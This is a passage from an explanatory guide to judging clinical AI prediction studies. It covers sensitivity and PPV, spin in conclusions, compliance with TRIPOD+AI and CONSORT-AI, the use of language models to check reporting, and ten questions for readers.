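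The reader can next look for sensitivity and PPV at the same threshold. Abstracts often have neither. In the cancer review, only 4 of the 62 abstracts gave a measure such as sensitivity or specificity, though 43 of the main texts did. If a paper gives only the sensitivity, the reader can work out the PPV from the numbers of events and alerts. For example, a model that finds 90% of 50 events with 900 alerts has 45 correct alerts, so its PPV is 5%.

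To support a claim that a model is useful, a study must compare doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes with and without the model. A test on old records is not enough, because even good alerts may change nothing. The NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* summarises a US trial with 6,030 patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% under usual care.

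Even a successful randomised trial may not have measured whether patients did better. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found favourable main results in 70 of 86 trials. But in 46 of the 86, the main result concerned diagnostic performance, such as how many abnormalities doctors detected. Of the 16 trials with an unfavourable main result, eight reported a significant improvement in some secondary measure. A reader should therefore check that the abstract leads with the result the researchers had chosen as the main one.

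Finally, the limitations should affect the conclusion. If the conclusion would have been the same without the limitations paragraph, the researchers haven't taken the limitations seriously. The abstract of the 2019 AKI paper reports the numbers well, and its claim that the approach "may offer opportunities" for early treatment is suitably cautious. But it describes the data as covering "diverse clinical environments" without mentioning that 94% of the patients were men. The title calls the approach "clinically applicable", although nobody had yet tried it on a ward. A better final sentence would have said that the model still needed testing on more women and on current patients.

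### Overstated conclusions

"Spin" is reporting that makes findings look better than they are, whether or not the authors intend it. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for finding spin in prediction studies. It lists seven spin practices, in which the authors' description does not match what the study did or found, and 14 "facilitators", which are gaps that force readers to guess. For example, authors might report a performance figure from a development study without saying whether they corrected it for overfitting.

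A strong word is not always spin. "Excellent" may be fair for a model that did very well in a large external test, so the reader has to check suspicious phrases against the methods and results. In one of the framework's examples, researchers called their model the "best option to implement" for predicting fatty liver disease, although they had only developed it and not tested it elsewhere. Authors can also spin by making an older model look worse than it is to justify building a new one.

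Spin of this kind was common in the late 2010s. In Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards in studies*, 21 of 152 machine-learning papers recommended in the abstract that doctors use the model in daily practice. Twenty of those 21 had no external validation. That is 95% of the papers whose abstracts made a recommendation, but 13% of all 152 papers. The problem was more common in the main texts, where 74 of 133 studies recommended clinical use without external validation.

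Similarly, 11 of the 62 cancer studies proposed clinical use as the next step, although none of the 11 had assessed clinical utility, for example with a decision curve, and only three had assessed calibration. Of the 32 studies that compared their models with published ones, 19 reported that their own were better, but Dhiman and colleagues found only one that had formally tested a published model alongside its own. The others compared performance figures from different patients, which can differ even if the models are equally good.

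### What prediction studies leave out

Authors report the AUROC far more often than the measures a hospital needs to plan for alerts. In external validation, only 4 of the 71 covid-19 models had no reported AUROC or equivalent, but 39 had no reported sensitivity. Calibration is also often missing. Only 11 of the 62 cancer studies reported it. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, a 2026 review, found no assessment of calibration in 90% of 1,417 external validation analyses.

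Recent reviews give very different rates of overall compliance with TRIPOD+AI. Partheniadis and colleagues found 28.4% compliance in machine-learning studies of covid-19. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) gives an average of 60% for 28 studies of cancer patients. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026) gives a median of 65% for 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025) reports almost complete compliance on most items.

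Much of this spread probably comes from how strictly the reviewers scored, though some fields may report better than others. A compliance rate therefore means little without the scoring rule. None of the covid-19 papers met all the requirements for abstracts, whereas all 28 papers in the sexual health review passed on the abstract. The covid-19 reviewers counted an item as reported only if the paper covered every applicable part of it. Under that rule, a paper with an independent 80% chance of covering each of four parts has only a 41% chance of covering all four.

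Nearly all the papers behind the covid-19 rate appeared in 2020 or 2021, before TRIPOD+AI came out in 2024, so their authors could not have followed it. Conventional models scored higher, at 38.1%, but the reviewers assessed them with the older TRIPOD checklist, so part of the gap may come from TRIPOD+AI being harder to satisfy.

Results for individual items are more informative. Only 23% of the oesophageal cancer studies provided code, and 17% dealt with class imbalance. None of the studies reviewed in *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* (2025) explained its sample size, and 26 (52%) didn't report whether data were missing or how the authors handled the gaps.

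### What randomised trials leave out

Trials of AI seem to be better reported. A 2024 review by a team working with the developers of CONSORT-AI covered 65 randomised trials from the guideline's first two years. The median trial met 90% of the items, although only 10 trials stated that they had used CONSORT-AI and 41 mentioned no reporting guideline.

A trial could score 90% and still omit five items, because the reviewers scored 51 items, counting subitems, and gave credit for any that did not apply. Those five could be the algorithm's version, access to the AI or its code, the handling of poor-quality data, the analysis of errors, and the trial protocol, which were among the items trials most often left out. Only 20% of the trials stated the version, 31% gave access to the full protocol, and 42% explained whether others could get the AI or its code. Without the version, a hospital can't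 tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

Relatively few trials reported an analysis of performance errors, and the reviewers found this item hard to apply. When a program reads a scan, an error is usually easy to define. When an AI delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a bad reply may be subtle, and the reviewers could not say how a trial would detect errors other than obvious nonsense. They suggested that such trials might report harmful effects instead, but acknowledged that these can also be hard to detect.

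That is a reasonable fallback, but a trial team could often do more. Before the trial, it could list a few serious errors, such as failing to respond to a mention of suicide or advising a patient to stop a medicine. Clinicians could then look for these errors in a random sample of conversations. This would miss unexpected errors, but it would give readers an estimate of how often the listed ones occur.

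### What might raise compliance

Journals could require authors to follow the guidelines. Only 3 of the 52 journals in the review of trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI, and 4 of the 53 covid-19 papers appeared in journals that suggested TRIPOD. There is weak evidence that a requirement helps. Trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI had a median score of 100%, against 90% elsewhere, but only two trials were in such journals.

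The difference is larger for the older CONSORT 2010 guideline. The 30 trials in journals that required it had a median of 92%, and the 35 others had 82%. But the first group also did better on the AI items (86% against 79%), and the requirement cannot have caused that difference directly because CONSORT 2010 does not contain those items. Those journals probably have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, which may also explain part of the overall gap.

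Requiring a completed checklist at submission would add little work. Sixteen of the covid-19 papers claimed to follow TRIPOD, but only seven supplied the checklist. The reviewers of the 65 trials suggested that a journal's submission system could ask what kind of study the authors had done and automatically give them the right checklist. This would help authors who don't know which guideline applies. Somebody at the journal would still have to check the answers, since authors can enter a page number for information that isn't there.

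Software could do some of that checking. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested six language models on 41 trials and 11 CONSORT-AI items. The researchers asked each model whether a trial had reported each item, and compared its answers with a published review. The best model agreed with the review on 86.5% of items, which means it got about one and a half of the 11 items wrong per trial. The worst agreed on 61.9%. The models did poorly on several items that matter most here, including the algorithm version and the analysis of errors.

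Some of these apparent mistakes may have been errors in the answer key. When the researchers assessed the trials themselves, their agreement with the published review was far from perfect (kappa = 0.65). They queried the six models in April 2024, and today's models are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a journal could achieve now.

The same paper shows why people should still check the definitions. It defines "recall" as true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives, which is the formula for PPV. A reader who relied on the label would think the researchers had measured how many of the reported items the models found.

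For now, the best use of such software is probably to give authors, before they submit, a list of items that seem to be missing. If the program lists an item by mistake, the authors can point to the sentence it overlooked. Passing a paper that lacks an item is more dangerous, because people may not check again. A journal that wants to automate the check should measure how often this happens and require the program to quote the supporting passage for each item it marks as present.

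### Why a complete report can describe a poor study

Better compliance would not improve the studies themselves. Suppose a team tests its model on only 30 patients with AKI, detects 18 of them, and reports a sensitivity of 60% with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. Readers still would not know whether the model misses a quarter of cases or more than half. *Spin in dental publications* similarly notes that authors who follow a checklist can still add spin to their conclusions.

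Quality assessments in reviews suggest that poor studies are common. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* (2026) used PROBAST+AI and rated 25 of 33 studies at high risk of bias. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a 2026 review of brain injury studies, gave that rating to all 10 prediction studies it assessed. In the review of liver failure models, which used the older PROBAST, 99.5% of the assessments were high risk. When nearly every study gets the same rating, the specific reasons for it are more useful to a reader choosing between them. In the liver review, these reasons included having fewer than 100 events.

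Incomplete reporting makes risk-of-bias ratings harder to interpret. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) omitted a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many older papers lacked the necessary details, so the results would mostly have reflected missing information rather than demonstrated bias. A complete report at least lets a reviewer distinguish flaws in a study from gaps in its description.

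Cabitza and colleagues want leading journals to go further and require external validation on large independent datasets, tests in varied settings, and reporting of calibration and uncertainty. Applying these requirements to every paper could keep out small early studies that other researchers might build on. A narrower rule seems better, one that requires external validation, calibration and some evidence of clinical benefit only when authors recommend a model for clinical use. Authors who can't meet it could still publish the model as a first step. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended daily use, 20 would have failed this rule.

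### Ten questions for a reader

A reader with half an hour and the full paper can ask:

1. What exactly did the model predict, how far ahead, and how did the researchers decide whether the event had happened?
2. What is each percentage a share of: patients, admissions, episodes or alerts?
3. What are the sensitivity and the PPV at the same threshold, and do the counts in the paper give the same figures?
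4. Who chose the threshold, for what decision, and did they choose it before seeing the test results?
5. How many events were there in the test data, and how wide are the confidence intervals?
6. Could the model have used information from after the prediction, or signs that staff already suspected the problem?
7. Do the estimated risks match the observed frequencies near the threshold, and does the model have a higher net benefit than alerting for everybody or nobody?
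8. Which cases did the model miss, how serious were they, and did anyone review the missed cases as carefully as the false alerts?
9. Has anyone tested the same version of the model at another hospital, and how well did it work for patients like those who will be using it?
10. If the authors recommend using the model, did they measure its effect on doctors' decisions or patients' health, and does the conclusion reflect the study's limitations?
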